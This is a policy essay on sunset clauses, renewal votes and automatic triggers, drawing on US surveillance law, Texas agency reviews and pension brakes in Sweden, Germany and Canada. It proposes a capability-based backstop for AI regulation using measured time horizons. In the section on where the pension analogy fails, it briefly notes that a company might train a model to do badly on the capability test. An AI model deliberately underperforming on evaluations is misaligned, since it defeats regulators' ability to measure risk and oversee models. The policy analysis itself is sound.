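The US Constitution contains an early sunset clause, which bars Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton argued in the *Federalist Papers* that this limit would force legislators to deliberate and vote in front of their constituents. He predicted that the opposition party would use each vote to alert the public. Gersen calls this plausible but not obviously right, because legislators may pass a temporary law more easily and then examine it less closely at renewal. Congress still funds the army under the two-year limit, but its members rarely debate whether to have an army.

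Gersen nevertheless recommends temporary laws for newly recognised risks, when legislators know little and will soon know more. The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás makes a related case in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), arguing that expiry dates can help law keep up with innovation if somebody evaluates the law before it expires. Kysar rejects most of this in *Lasting legislation* (2011), arguing that, given how legislatures actually work, sunset clauses lack the benefits their supporters claim and damage the political process.

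This disagreement is partly about which mistake to worry about. Gersen's main case is American law after the September 2001 attacks, when the danger was that Congress would do too much in a hurry and be stuck with the result. With slow-moving AI risks, a legislature is more likely to do too little and then stop paying attention.

Legislators truly reconsider a law at renewal if they receive fresh evidence beforehand, can change the text, and might plausibly refuse to renew it. If they only move the expiry date, they extend the law without reviewing it.

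### Texas: an expiry date with a review attached

Texas requires an evaluation before the deadline. Under a 1977 law, most state agencies expire on a set date, usually every twelve years, unless the legislature passes a bill to continue them. Before that date, the agency assesses itself, and the staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission review it separately. The commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, then holds hearings and recommends whether to keep the agency and what to change. If the legislature does nothing, the agency has a year to shut down.

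The Texas legislature has abolished about 40 agencies and merged or transferred about 50 more, by the commission's own count. It has adopted roughly 80 per cent of the commission's recent recommendations, whereas the British government accepted only 23 per cent of the Climate Change Committee's. The Texas commission has two large advantages over that committee. Most of its members are legislators, who can judge what their colleagues will accept, and its recommendations go into a bill that must pass for the agency to survive. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes this kind of review as a bargaining tool that makes a legislature's threat to an agency credible and gives the legislature influence over the agency's agenda.

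Politicians can use the threat of expiry for unrelated purposes. In 2017 the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, was about to expire along with several smaller bodies. Dan Patrick, who presided over the state Senate, held back a bill to extend them while he pressed the House to act on property taxes and on transgender people's use of public toilets. Nobody in the dispute wanted Texas to stop licensing doctors, but the governor had to call a special session to keep the board from expiring.

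About half the US states passed sunset laws after Colorado did in 1976, and some later suspended theirs. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a statistical study he wrote with T. Jones. Sunsets on agencies were most consistently associated with economic gains, though the gains varied a good deal between states. Sunsets on rules helped only if legislators seriously examined each rule and it lapsed unless they acted. Otherwise the dates became "symbolic deadlines". The study measured economic effects, not political attention, but these conditions are relevant to attention too, because nobody has a reason to prepare for a deadline that everyone expects the legislature to extend.

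### American surveillance powers

Congress has put expiry dates on surveillance powers since 2001, so these powers offer the longest series of renewals on one subject.

| Year | What Congress did | Kind of decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Made 14 of the 16 temporary powers in the Patriot Act permanent, with some new safeguards | Partial reconsideration |
| 2011 | Extended the last three temporary powers for four years, unchanged | Routine extension |
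| 2015 | Let the three powers lapse for a day, then restored them and ended bulk collection of phone records | Reconsideration |
| 2020 | Let the three powers lapse and never restored them | Lapse through deadlock |
| 2024 | Renewed Section 702 for two years and tightened the rules on searches | Reconsideration |
| 2026 | Extended Section 702 by a few weeks, then let it lapse | Lapse through deadlock |

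The 2011 and 2015 decisions concerned the same powers. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed how the government was using one of them to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. His disclosure gave critics an argument to make when the expiry date brought another vote in 2015. In 2011 there had been no such disclosure, and Congress postponed the expiry date.

The 2020 lapse is a near-textbook case of deadlock. The House passed a renewal in March, and in May the Senate passed a version with stronger privacy protections by 80 votes to 16. President Trump threatened a veto, and House leaders dropped the vote. Although both houses had majorities for some form of renewal, the powers lapsed. Investigators could still use them in cases already open.

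Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a larger programme, lets agencies require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. It had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. The agencies also collect messages between those targets and Americans, which the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can search without a warrant. Every renewal since 2008 has set a new expiry date, and Congress has generally made its changes to the law during renewals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*.

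In 2024 a proposal to require a warrant for FBI searches for Americans' data failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie. Congress instead wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures into law. The searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to FBI figures in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The new law can't explain the whole drop, because the FBI already had those procedures. But the approaching deadline gave the bureau a reason to limit its searches before legislators voted.

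Disputes over an appointment and a voting bill muddled the debate at the latest deadline. On 11 June 2026 the House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that Democrats who normally supported the programme voted against the extension because President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames Trump for tying renewal to a voting bill that he could not get through Congress. The objection to Pulte was partly relevant to surveillance, because he would have had authority over sensitive searches, but the voting bill was unrelated.

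Section 702 lapsed the next day, for the first time since its passage in 2008, but collection continued. A special court approves the programme for a year at a time, and each approval remains valid for its full term even if the statute expires. The current one lasts until 17 March 2027. This may be why Congress could tolerate the lapse. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the programme (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). If collection had stopped overnight, legislators would have faced far more pressure to renew the law at once, whatever their doubts.

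In November, supporters of the programme planned to attach its renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress met. The incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). More than 25 civil society groups objected to adding the renewal without a separate debate and vote. Senator Ron Wyden, who wants a warrant requirement, said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether the bill would include the renewal.

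Opponents of warrantless searches would probably not have made this much progress against a permanent law. They see Section 702 as an emergency power that should lapse by default, while the intelligence agencies see it as a safeguard against terrorism and think the expiry date leaves the country exposed. People will disagree in the same way about many powers over AI, such as a government's power to block the release of a dangerous model.

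### A popular law that Congress cannot renew

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has attracted much less opposition. It protects companies from certain lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share information about cyberattacks with the government or each other. Congress set it to expire after ten years. It lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), Congress ended each lapse with a temporary extension, and a third temporary extension moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026.

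A long renewal has support in both parties and both houses, and a House committee approved one unanimously. But Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, is blocking it unless Congress also bars officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that his talks with the committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, have made no progress. Because the law expires, Paul can press his demand by refusing to agree to a renewal, whereas he would have needed a majority to amend a permanent law.

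The lapses seem to have done limited damage so far. Michael Daniel, who leads an association through which companies share such information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from joining in, and said the fight had distracted people from other cybersecurity policy questions.

That distraction is a serious drawback of the sunset clause, because the law does need a second look. Congress wrote it before generative AI existed, and Daniel would like its definitions to cover newer threats, such as copying a model by training another on its outputs. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups argue AI has made fast sharing more urgent and have asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal in the defence bill. Yet after more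 than a year of deadlines, Congress has repeatedly extended the 2015 law without updating it. Daniel suggests a medium-length renewal of the present text, to give legislators time to work on the AI questions.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

American legislators have already put expiry dates into AI proposals. The most prominent is in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published on 4 June 2026. It would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but states could still regulate how people use them. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the safety rules. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the safety laws of California,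 New York and Illinois, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

If nobody acted when the three years were up, states would regain their power to regulate development, and AI companies would have to ask Congress for more time. In theory, this default suits a slow-moving risk better than the reverse. An earlier proposal, much more generous to the companies, would have banned enforcement of state AI laws for ten years. The House passed it in 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

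The time limit did little to reassure critics of the 2026 draft. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake" because it turns the minimum standard set by the states into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control but thought it offered too little protection in return for what it took from the states. Industry and labour groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

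Critics can also point to the federal ban on internet access taxes. In 1998 Congress barred states from imposing these taxes for three years, to protect a young industry. It extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. States would have gained if the ban had expired, but internet companies had a strong incentive to track the deadlines, and few legislators wanted to vote for a tax on their constituents' internet bills. AI companies would have at least as much money ahead of a 2029 or 2030 deadline, and a similar argument about protecting innovation.

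AI could also become much more capable during the three-year ban. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about a thousandfold before the ban expired. Meanwhile, states would have little chance to learn how to regulate AI development, so they might not be ready when they regained the power to do so.

Congress had not passed the draft by early December 2026. Sponsors of any bill still unfinished when the new Congress meets in January will have to reintroduce it and win support from Democratic majorities in both houses.

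### Utah, Texas and the European Union

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 was due to expire after one year, on 1 May 2025. It required businesses to disclose in some circumstances that a customer was dealing with generative AI. It also created a state AI office, which can offer companies temporary relief from certain rules while they test a product. Legislators later moved the expiry date to 1 July 2027 and, in the same session, narrowed the disclosure duty. Most businesses now have to disclose only when a customer clearly asks, while licensed professionals must volunteer the information only in higher-risk dealings.

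Legislators did reconsider, changing the content as well as the expiry date, but they also weakened the safeguard. Customers who do not know they are talking to a machine are unlikely to campaign for the right to be told, whereas businesses know what each disclosure costs them. If the legislature forgets the 2027 date, businesses that dislike disclosure will gain. One way to protect a safeguard from expiring is to tie it to something its opponents want. Here, companies that use the state office to test products would lose their access to relief, which gives at least part of the industry a reason to seek renewal.

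Texas set an expiry date for a body that might have noticed oversight eroding. In 2023 it created an advisory council on AI in state government and required agencies to list the automated systems they used to make or support decisions. The law abolished the council on 1 January 2025. Texas returned to the subject later that year with broader rules on government AI, but a single inventory cannot show whether officials are checking less than before.

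The European Union's recent postponement of its rules for high-risk AI is in effect a temporary exemption. If nobody acts, the rules will apply from their new dates in 2027 and 2028, a default that favours the people these systems judge. The previous default also favoured them, since most of the rules were due to apply in August 2026, but companies that wanted more time got it in July.

| Provision | Expiry date | What happens if nobody acts | Who gains |
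|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan ban on state rules for AI development | Three years after it begins | States can regulate development again | States, and groups that want stricter rules |
| Utah's AI Policy Act | 1 July 2027 | Disclosure duties and the state AI office end | Businesses that prefer not to disclose |
| Texas advisory council on government AI | 1 January 2025 (expired) | The council closed | Agencies that disliked outside scrutiny |
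| EU delay for high-risk AI | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | The rules take effect | People subject to high-risk systems |

### When a permission becomes too important to lapse

On this evidence, an expiry date is safest when attached to a permission to reduce oversight. For example, a law could let a benefits agency issue decisions without a caseworker reading each file, but only for three years at a time. To renew the permission, the agency would have to show that its staff could still decide a sample of claims unaided. If ministers forgot the date, the permission would lapse and caseworkers would have to start reading each file again.

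The threat to let the permission lapse is credible only while the agency could comply. In the third year, it might manage with overtime and a backlog. By the tenth year, its experienced caseworkers would be gone, and a lapse would stop payments to thousands of people. No minister would allow that, so renewal would be automatic and the test would be a formality. Section 702 shows how dependence can protect a temporary power. Its supporters' best argument is that much of the president's briefing relies on it, and that share could grow with every renewal.

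The first expiry date therefore has to come early. If the agency lost 13 per cent of its remaining capacity each year, the rate in Sahoo's simulation, it would still have about two-thirds after three years but only a quarter after ten. The law could also end the permission in stages, starting with the newest kinds of claim, so that refusing to renew it would cause only delays that a minister could politically survive. And it could name in advance what takes effect at expiry if ministers fail to decide.

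## Can a rule act when nobody is watching?

Pension laws in many countries already specify what happens if ministers fail to decide. Populations age slowly, and few politicians want to cut pensions or raise contributions, so legislators have often left these changes to automatic triggers. A trigger needs less political attention than a review or a renewal vote, but somebody has to calculate the figure that sets it off, and politicians can still stop the change.

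In 2021 De Tavernier and Boulhol, pension analysts at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), found such mechanisms in about two-thirds of its member countries, most of which are rich democracies. For example, seven countries linked the retirement age to life expectancy, and seven had a rule for balancing the whole scheme's budget. The OECD's *Old-age pensions* (2026) gives the same proportion but no new list of countries.

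### From fail-safes to alarm bells

Most of these mechanisms are fully automatic, but in Denmark parliament has to approve each rise in the pension age. The rise takes effect 15 years later, so members vote for a change that doesn't affect current pensioners. Canada's mechanism applies only if politicians fail to act.

*The Politics of Automatic Stabilization Mechanisms in Public Pension Programs* (Weaver, 2011) ranks triggers from strong "fail-safes" to weak "alarm bells". The table adapts Weaver's scale.

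| What happens when the measure crosses the line | Example |
|---|---|
| Pensions or contributions change by themselves | Sweden, Germany |
| A default applies unless ministers agree on an alternative | Canada |
| Parliament votes on each change | Denmark's pension age |
| The government must propose or take measures, with no default | US Medicare warning; Austria's new pension rule |
| Officials publish a report | Yearly report on US Social Security |

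A 2003 law requires the trustees of Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people, to issue a warning if they project, two years running, that general tax revenue will soon have to cover more than 45 per cent of the scheme's spending. The president must then send Congress a bill, which Congress is supposed to consider quickly. The trustees issued their first warning in 2007, and President George W. Bush sent a bill early the next year. That July the House of Representatives voted to set aside the timetable for quick consideration, and the bill went no further. Neither party lost anything by refusing to negotiate, because Medicare's taxes and benefits stayed as they were.

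### Forecasts or recent figures

Legislators can base a trigger on projections or on recent trends, a distinction Weaver draws. A projection can give decades of warning, but small changes in its assumptions make a large difference over a long period, and politicians may press forecasters to choose convenient assumptions. Forecasters can also be wrong without any pressure. According to the OECD's *Recent pension reforms* (2025), UN projections from 1994 put the average birth rate in OECD countries at 2.01 children per woman in 2025. By 2024, the estimate for 2025 was 1.46. A trigger that relied on the older projections would have gone off too late.

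Recent figures are harder to dispute, but they rise and fall with the economy. If unemployment falls, there are more workers per pensioner, so a pension scheme can look healthier for a year or two even though the population is still ageing.

Legislators must also decide whether the trigger should prevent a crisis or respond to one. American Social Security has a trigger that responds to a crisis. The program cannot borrow, so when its reserve runs out it must cut benefits to match its income. In 2021 its trustees expected this to happen in 2033, with a sudden cut of about 24 per cent. Canada projects its pension finances 75 years ahead and would make a much smaller change much sooner. An early trigger imposes a loss before people can see the problem, but a late one may require a loss so large that no government would allow it.

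The time between adjustments has a similar effect. Italy planned to update its pension formula every ten years to account for longer lives. When the first update came due in 2005, the accumulated change was so large that the government suspended the update until 2010. Yearly adjustments are smaller, but some are bound to fall just before an election.

### Sweden's brake

Swedish workers and employers contribute 16 per cent of pay to the main public pension, which spends most of the money on current pensioners. Each worker's account records contributions and normally grows in line with average wages. The account holds no cash, so the scheme could owe more than it will be able to pay.

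To check for this, the Swedish Pensions Agency calculates a balance ratio every year:

Balance ratio = (contribution asset + buffer fund) ÷ pension liability

The contribution asset is the value of the future contributions that can go towards pensions already promised. The agency estimates it by multiplying a year's contributions by the average time between paying a krona in and getting it back, about 31 years. The buffer fund holds past surpluses, and the pension liability is everything the scheme owes to workers and pensioners. Pensionsmyndigheten's *Orange rapport 2025*, the agency's annual accounts, gives these figures in billions of kronor:

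(11,370 + 2,234) ÷ 11,859 = 1.147

Assets therefore exceeded liabilities by about 15 per cent. If the ratio falls below 1, the "brake" reduces the growth of both accounts and pensions until the scheme balances again. Since 2017 it has applied only a third of the shortfall each year. Suppose the ratio fell to 0.97 while wages grew by 3 per cent. The shortfall is 3 per cent, so the brake would multiply that year's growth by 0.99:

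1.03 × 0.99 = 1.0197

Workers' accounts would grow by about 2 per cent instead of 3, and pensions already in payment would rise by about 0.4 per cent instead of 1.4. These pensions normally rise by about 1.6 percentage points less than wages because retirees receive a higher starting pension in exchange. Once the scheme recovered, accounts and pensions would grow faster until they reached the level they would have had without the brake.

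The 2008 financial crisis triggered the brake for the first time. About 60 per cent of the buffer fund was in shares, according to the Center for Retirement Research (2009), and the fund lost more than a fifth of its value that year. The brake was due to cut pensions by 3.28 per cent in 2010, when Sweden had a general election. A former finance minister proposed putting 200 billion kronor of tax revenue into the scheme to avoid the cut.

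The decision went to a working group of the five parties that had agreed on the pension reform in the 1990s. The group refused to add tax revenue but changed the calculation to use the fund's average value over three years, which spread out the losses. The brake took effect in 2010 and pensions fell. The Swedish Government then proposed a tax cut for pensioners large enough to raise most pensioner households' disposable income despite the brake. The pension scheme stayed in balance but, as De Tavernier and Boulhol point out, the tax cut moved part of the cost to the general budget, which the reform had aimed to avoid.

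Softening the brake was partly political, but it also had merit. Barr and Diamond (2011), in *Improving Sweden's Automatic Pension Adjustment Mechanism*, found that the original design could cause large shocks for retirees and could favour workers at their expense. Retirees have little time to make up a loss, so spreading it over several years is a reasonable improvement. But politicians discovered the need for this change only when the cut was about to happen.

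Sweden has since added a trigger that works in the other direction. From 2027, in any year when the ratio exceeds 1.15, the scheme will pay out a third of the excess to workers and pensioners. IPE, a pensions magazine, reports that nobody in parliament submitted a motion against the bill. According to the bill, from the Swedish social affairs ministry (Socialdepartementet), the working group that proposed the trigger now includes all eight parties in parliament. The ratio was 1.1695 for 2026 but is 1.1472 for 2027, just too low for a payout in the first year. This will be a small test of whether politicians can leave the rule alone when voters were expecting money.

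### Germany's sustainability factor

Germany first tried an automatic trigger in 1997, when Helmut Kohl's government passed a "demographic factor" that would slow the growth of pensions as people lived longer. The Social Democrats campaigned against it and withdrew it after they won the 1998 election. By 2004 they had accepted that the problem was real and introduced their own "sustainability factor".

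German pensions mostly follow wages. The sustainability factor lowers the yearly increase when the ratio of pensioners to contributors rises, and raises it when the ratio falls. It passes on a quarter of the change in the ratio. If wages rise by 3 per cent and the ratio rises by 2 per cent, pensions rise by about 2.5 per cent. Contribution rates must also go up if the scheme's reserve falls too low, so workers share the cost.

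Politicians have limited the formula several times. The law forbids cutting pensions, so they stayed the same in 2005, 2006 and 2010, when the formula would have reduced them. In 2008, the year before an election, parliament suspended another part of the formula for two years, the "Riester factor", which held pensions down to reflect workers' growing private savings. Pensions rose by 1.1 per cent that year instead of 0.46 per cent. The sustainability factor stayed in force, and in 2009 it raised pensions slightly because employment had grown, even though the long-term trend had not improved. This illustrates the weakness of triggers that depend on recent figures.

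A law passed in 2018 guaranteed that until 2025 the formula would not push the pension of an average earner with a 45-year career below 48 per cent of average net pay. In December 2025 parliament extended this guarantee to 2031, with the federal budget covering the cost. De Tavernier and Boulhol had expected population ageing to have its largest effect on the scheme between about 2025 and 2035. The sustainability factor is still in the law, but the guarantee will limit its effect for much of that decade.

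### Canada's backstop

In 1997 the Canadian government and eight of the ten provinces agreed to rescue the Canada Pension Plan, a contributory scheme that was running short of money. They raised contributions from 5.85 to 9.9 per cent of pay over six years and added a backstop for any future shortfall:

1. Every three years, the Chief Actuary calculates the lowest contribution rate that would pay for pensions over the next 75 years.
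2. If this rate is higher than the legal one, the federal and provincial finance ministers try to agree on a remedy.
3. If they fail, contributions rise by half of the gap, in steps over three years. Pensions in payment also stop rising with prices until the next report.

Suppose the legal rate is 9.9 per cent and the actuary finds that the scheme needs 10.5 per cent. Without an agreement, contributions would rise by about 0.1 points a year to 10.2 per cent, and pensioners would lose three years of inflation increases. Workers, employers and pensioners would all dislike this, which gives ministers from every side a reason to look for something better. The federal cabinet can cancel these default changes, but it would have to issue an order and take the blame.

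The backstop has never taken effect. It came close at its first review, in 1998, when early estimates suggested that contributions would need to rise by 0.1 per cent of pay. The government dismissed the Chief Actuary, Bernard Dussault, shortly before his report was due. Dussault said finance officials had pressed him to change his assumptions, while the government said the dismissal had nothing to do with his conclusions. A consultant finished the report, using assumptions that some critics thought too optimistic, and found a surplus of 0.1 per cent. Whatever the reason for the dismissal, a trigger gives politicians a strong motive to influence whoever calculates the measure. Later reports, up to the time of Weaver's study, showed surpluses and caused no such dispute.

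### When triggers survive

A minister who wants to raise contributions or cut pensions normally has to persuade colleagues. If a trigger makes the change automatically, De Tavernier and Boulhol explain, anyone who wants to stop it must instead justify weakening the scheme. But that argument is often easy to win just before an election, as the German case suggests.

| Trigger | Agreement at adoption | Outcome |
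|---|---|---|
| Sweden's brake | Five parties, in government and opposition | Took effect in 2010, after softening |
| Canada's backstop | Federal government and eight provinces | Intact but never used |
| Germany's demographic factor | Governing parties only | Withdrawn after the next election |
| Germany's sustainability factor | Most main parties accepted the need for action | In force, but limited by a guarantee |
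| Spain's 2013 pension index | No wide agreement | Suspended in 2019 after protests |

Weaver concludes that triggers last best when the parties that adopted them keep cooperating, like members of a cartel, and none breaks the agreement to win votes. He found that triggers are most at risk when the losses are large and an election is near. De Tavernier and Boulhol also stress broad support and small, frequent adjustments. They add that a trigger should not be used to repair a scheme already in deficit. Spain tried this in 2013 with an index that held pension increases to 0.25 per cent a year from 2014 to 2017. Parliament gave way to pensioners, who could see their incomes falling behind prices.

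These conclusions come from a few rich countries with capable statistical offices. Canada's ministers have never had to accept an unpopular default, so its record is little evidence of whether they would. Sweden is the best test. Its brake took effect in an election year, which suggests that agreement between the parties can matter more than timing. Even there, the parties reduced the immediate loss before letting it happen.

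### Companies' promises to pause

AI companies have written triggers of their own. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised to define the levels at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Anthropic had adopted a similar rule in September 2023. If its models became too capable for its safeguards, it would pause training until the safeguards caught up.

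Part of this rule worked. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the level that required them. But adding safeguards burdens a company much less than stopping does, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors raced ahead. In the revised policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic replaced the old rule with a promise to publish regular reports on risk, and said it would consider a delay if it was leading the field and thought there was a significant danger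 of catastrophe.

Chris Painter of METR worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm, which is almost exactly how a slow-moving risk behaves. In November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and The Next Web reported that the organisers cited the February decision among their reasons.

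Anthropic's argument about competitors is plausible, but the company could have made the same argument in 2023, when it adopted the promise. The pension cases help to explain why the promise did not last. The rule bound only one company, which could change it without anyone else's consent. The loss from pausing would have been large and immediate, since a company that stopped for a few months could lose its place among the leaders. Ministers feel the greatest pressure to override a trigger near an election, whereas a company faces competition all the time. These are reasons to doubt promises that companies can revise by themselves, but not to doubt a trigger that applies to every company at once, which would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of stopping.

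### Thresholds in law

Existing laws apply thresholds to every company they cover, but crossing one mostly leads to more paperwork. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's threshold helps determine which companies must publish a safety framework. Neither law prohibits training or releasing a model just because it crosses the threshold. Such thresholds also become outdated as training becomes more efficient.

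The US Senate's draft bill would go further by letting an official block unsafe models, but this depends on the official paying attention and being willing to act. If the official hesitated, the company could release the model.

### A backstop for AI capabilities

A legislature could reverse that default by copying Canada. Suppose a law set a "cleared level", the highest level of capability for which a regulator had accepted evidence that safeguards and human checks still worked. The measure here is a model's time horizon, though another would do. A public institute would test the most capable models, including those that companies had not yet released, and the law would work as follows:

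1. Every three months, the institute publishes the longest time horizon it has found and estimates how soon a model will reach the cleared level.
2. If less than six months remain, the institute issues a warning. Ministers and the regulator then have three months to agree on a response, such as requiring new safeguards and raising the cleared level.
3. If they do not agree, a default takes effect. Companies may release models above the cleared level only to customers whom the regulator has vetted. Public agencies may not hand any further kinds of decision to AI.
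4. The default ends when ministers and the regulator reach an agreement. The cabinet can cancel it earlier, but only by publishing an order with its reasons.

If the time horizon is H, the cleared level is L and the measure doubles every d months, the time remaining is

d × log₂(L/H)

Suppose the longest time horizon is 24 hours and the cleared level is 96 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the recent rate that METR reported, it would reach the cleared level after two doublings, or 7.2 months.

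| Month | Time horizon | Time remaining | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 hours | 7.2 months | Nothing |
| 3 | 43 hours | 4.2 months | Warning; negotiations begin |
| 6 | 76 hours | 1.2 months | Default takes effect if there is no agreement |
| 7.2 | 96 hours | None | A model reaches the cleared level |

The default would take effect only about five weeks before it was needed. If the doubling time fell to two months just after the warning, a model would reach 96 hours in about 2.3 months, before the negotiations had ended. The law should therefore add a second trigger that applies the default as soon as a model is measured above the cleared level.

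This design is meant to keep losses small, because triggers that impose large losses rarely last. Companies could still sell their existing models, and nobody's benefits would stop. As in Canada, the losses would fall on more than one group, so both companies and agencies would have a reason to press ministers for an agreement. In the benefits agency, caseworkers would continue to decide the kinds of claim they still handled until somebody had examined the next step. The default would not restore skills the agency had already lost.

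The legislature would need the main parties' support before setting the level, and would do best to set it soon after an election. It should also protect the institute's head from dismissal during a review, given what happened to Canada's Chief Actuary.

### Where the pension analogy fails

A Swedish balance ratio below 1 means that the pension scheme owes more than it can expect to pay, but a time horizon of 96 hours has no comparable meaning. The regulator would have to judge where danger begins, and companies could attack the chosen number as arbitrary. A company might also train a model to do badly on the test, whereas pensioners cannot change the country's average life expectancy to avoid a pension cut.

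Governments also pay public pensions themselves, so a rule that changes the payments takes effect everywhere it needs to, but an AI backstop would bind only companies within the country's reach. If models that anyone can download stay less than a year behind the best closed ones, restricting the release of closed models would delay wide access to a dangerous capability by only months, and the delay would help only if governments used it to prepare.

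Canadian ministers have years to correct a mistake in a 75-year projection, but ministers facing an AI warning would have only a few months to understand the evidence and negotiate. They might let the default take effect because they had run out of time, then cancel it when companies complained.

Mistakes in pension policy are also easier to reverse than mistakes in AI policy. Sweden could restore the pension growth its brake had removed, and a Canadian government could refund an unnecessary rise in contributions. If an AI trigger went off too early, companies would lose some revenue and the public would wait longer for useful products. If it went off too late, a government might be unable to recall a model or rebuild the staff who could have checked it. That difference favours a low cleared level, but this would also set off the backstop when the evidence of danger was weakest and ministers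 would find it hardest to defend.

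## What should be measured, and who should publish it?

An automatic trigger depends on the figure that sets it off, and a reviewer can compare this year with five years ago only if somebody recorded the right things at the time. A long-horizon indicator supplies that record. A good one meets four tests:

- It moves before the harm does, early enough for somebody to act.
- It stays comparable from year to year, so that a change in the figure reflects a change in the world and not in the method.
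- Its publisher is independent of the people whom a bad result would embarrass.
- A named person or body has to make a decision when the figure crosses a set level.

The yearly projections for US Social Security do well on the first two tests and fairly well on the third, but largely fail the fourth. Their history shows how much that failure matters.

### Social Security's depletion date and 75-year deficit

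The scheme's trustees publish two main figures each year. Actuaries at the Social Security Administration calculate both from assumptions about births, deaths, immigration, wages and interest rates.

The depletion date is when the scheme's reserves run out. To find it, the actuaries repeat one sum for each future year:

Reserves at end of year = reserves at start + income − spending

The US Social Security trust funds began 2024 with $2,788 billion, took in $1,418 billion, spent $1,485 billion and ended the year with $2,721 billion. The yearly shortfall grows as more people retire. In their 2025 report, the trustees expected the retirement and disability funds together to run out in 2034, after which income would cover 81 per cent of benefits. They expected the retirement fund alone to run out in 2033, but that August the chief actuary estimated that a new tax law had brought that date forward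 to late 2032.

The second figure, the actuarial balance, covers the next 75 years as a whole:

Actuarial balance = (reserves now + future income − future spending − final reserve) ÷ future taxable pay

The actuaries convert all future amounts into today's values and include a final reserve large enough for one year's spending. In 2025 the balance was −3.82 per cent of taxable pay, a shortfall of nearly four cents per dollar. The trustees also calculated that raising the payroll tax immediately by 3.65 percentage points would cover full benefits for the whole period, but that the rise would have to be 4.27 points if Congress waited until 2034.

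Both figures give decades of warning. Since 1994 the projected depletion date for the combined funds has stayed between 2029 and 2042, which is steady for a forecast of this length. The 75-year balance is not quite comparable from one year to the next, because each new calculation drops a past year and adds a distant, expensive one. This makes the deficit grow a little even if nothing else changes. The trustees therefore publish how much of each year's change comes from the shift in the 75-year period, from new laws and from revised assumptions.

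The report's independence is less secure. Four of the six trustees hold government office, and by 2025 the two seats reserved for the public had been empty for a decade. But the law requires the chief actuary, whom the agency's head can dismiss only for cause, to state in the report whether the assumptions are reasonable.

### Why the warnings produced so little action

In 1983, when Social Security's retirement fund was months from running out, Congress raised payroll taxes, began taxing some benefits and scheduled a higher retirement age. It has made no comparable changes since, although the trustees have reported a long-term deficit for more than thirty years.

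The disability fund suggests why. The same actuaries, using the same methods, projected that this fund would run out in late 2016. In autumn 2015 Congress moved part of the payroll tax from the retirement fund to this one. Legislators evidently believed the projection, but they acted only about a year before the projected date, and they chose a fix that cost voters nothing at the time.

Pensioners receive full benefits until the reserves run out, so a member of Congress loses nothing by ignoring the projection but attracts blame immediately by proposing higher taxes or lower benefits. The projection does not require Congress to vote. Congress has even added to the shortfall. A law signed in January 2025 raised benefits for some retired public employees, and the trustees named it that year as one reason the shortfall had grown.

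An AI indicator that isn't tied to a decision would probably fare no better, and it would give far less time to act. Its publisher could at least compare acting now with acting later, as the trustees do. For the benefits agency, that might mean comparing the cost of keeping 50 caseworkers trained this year with the cost of training 50 from scratch in five years.

### How long a task can AI complete?

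The best-known measure of capability accumulation is METR's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. They then fitted a curve to the results. In simplified form it is:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/H)ᵏ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, H is the model's time horizon, and k sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, that chance is one half.

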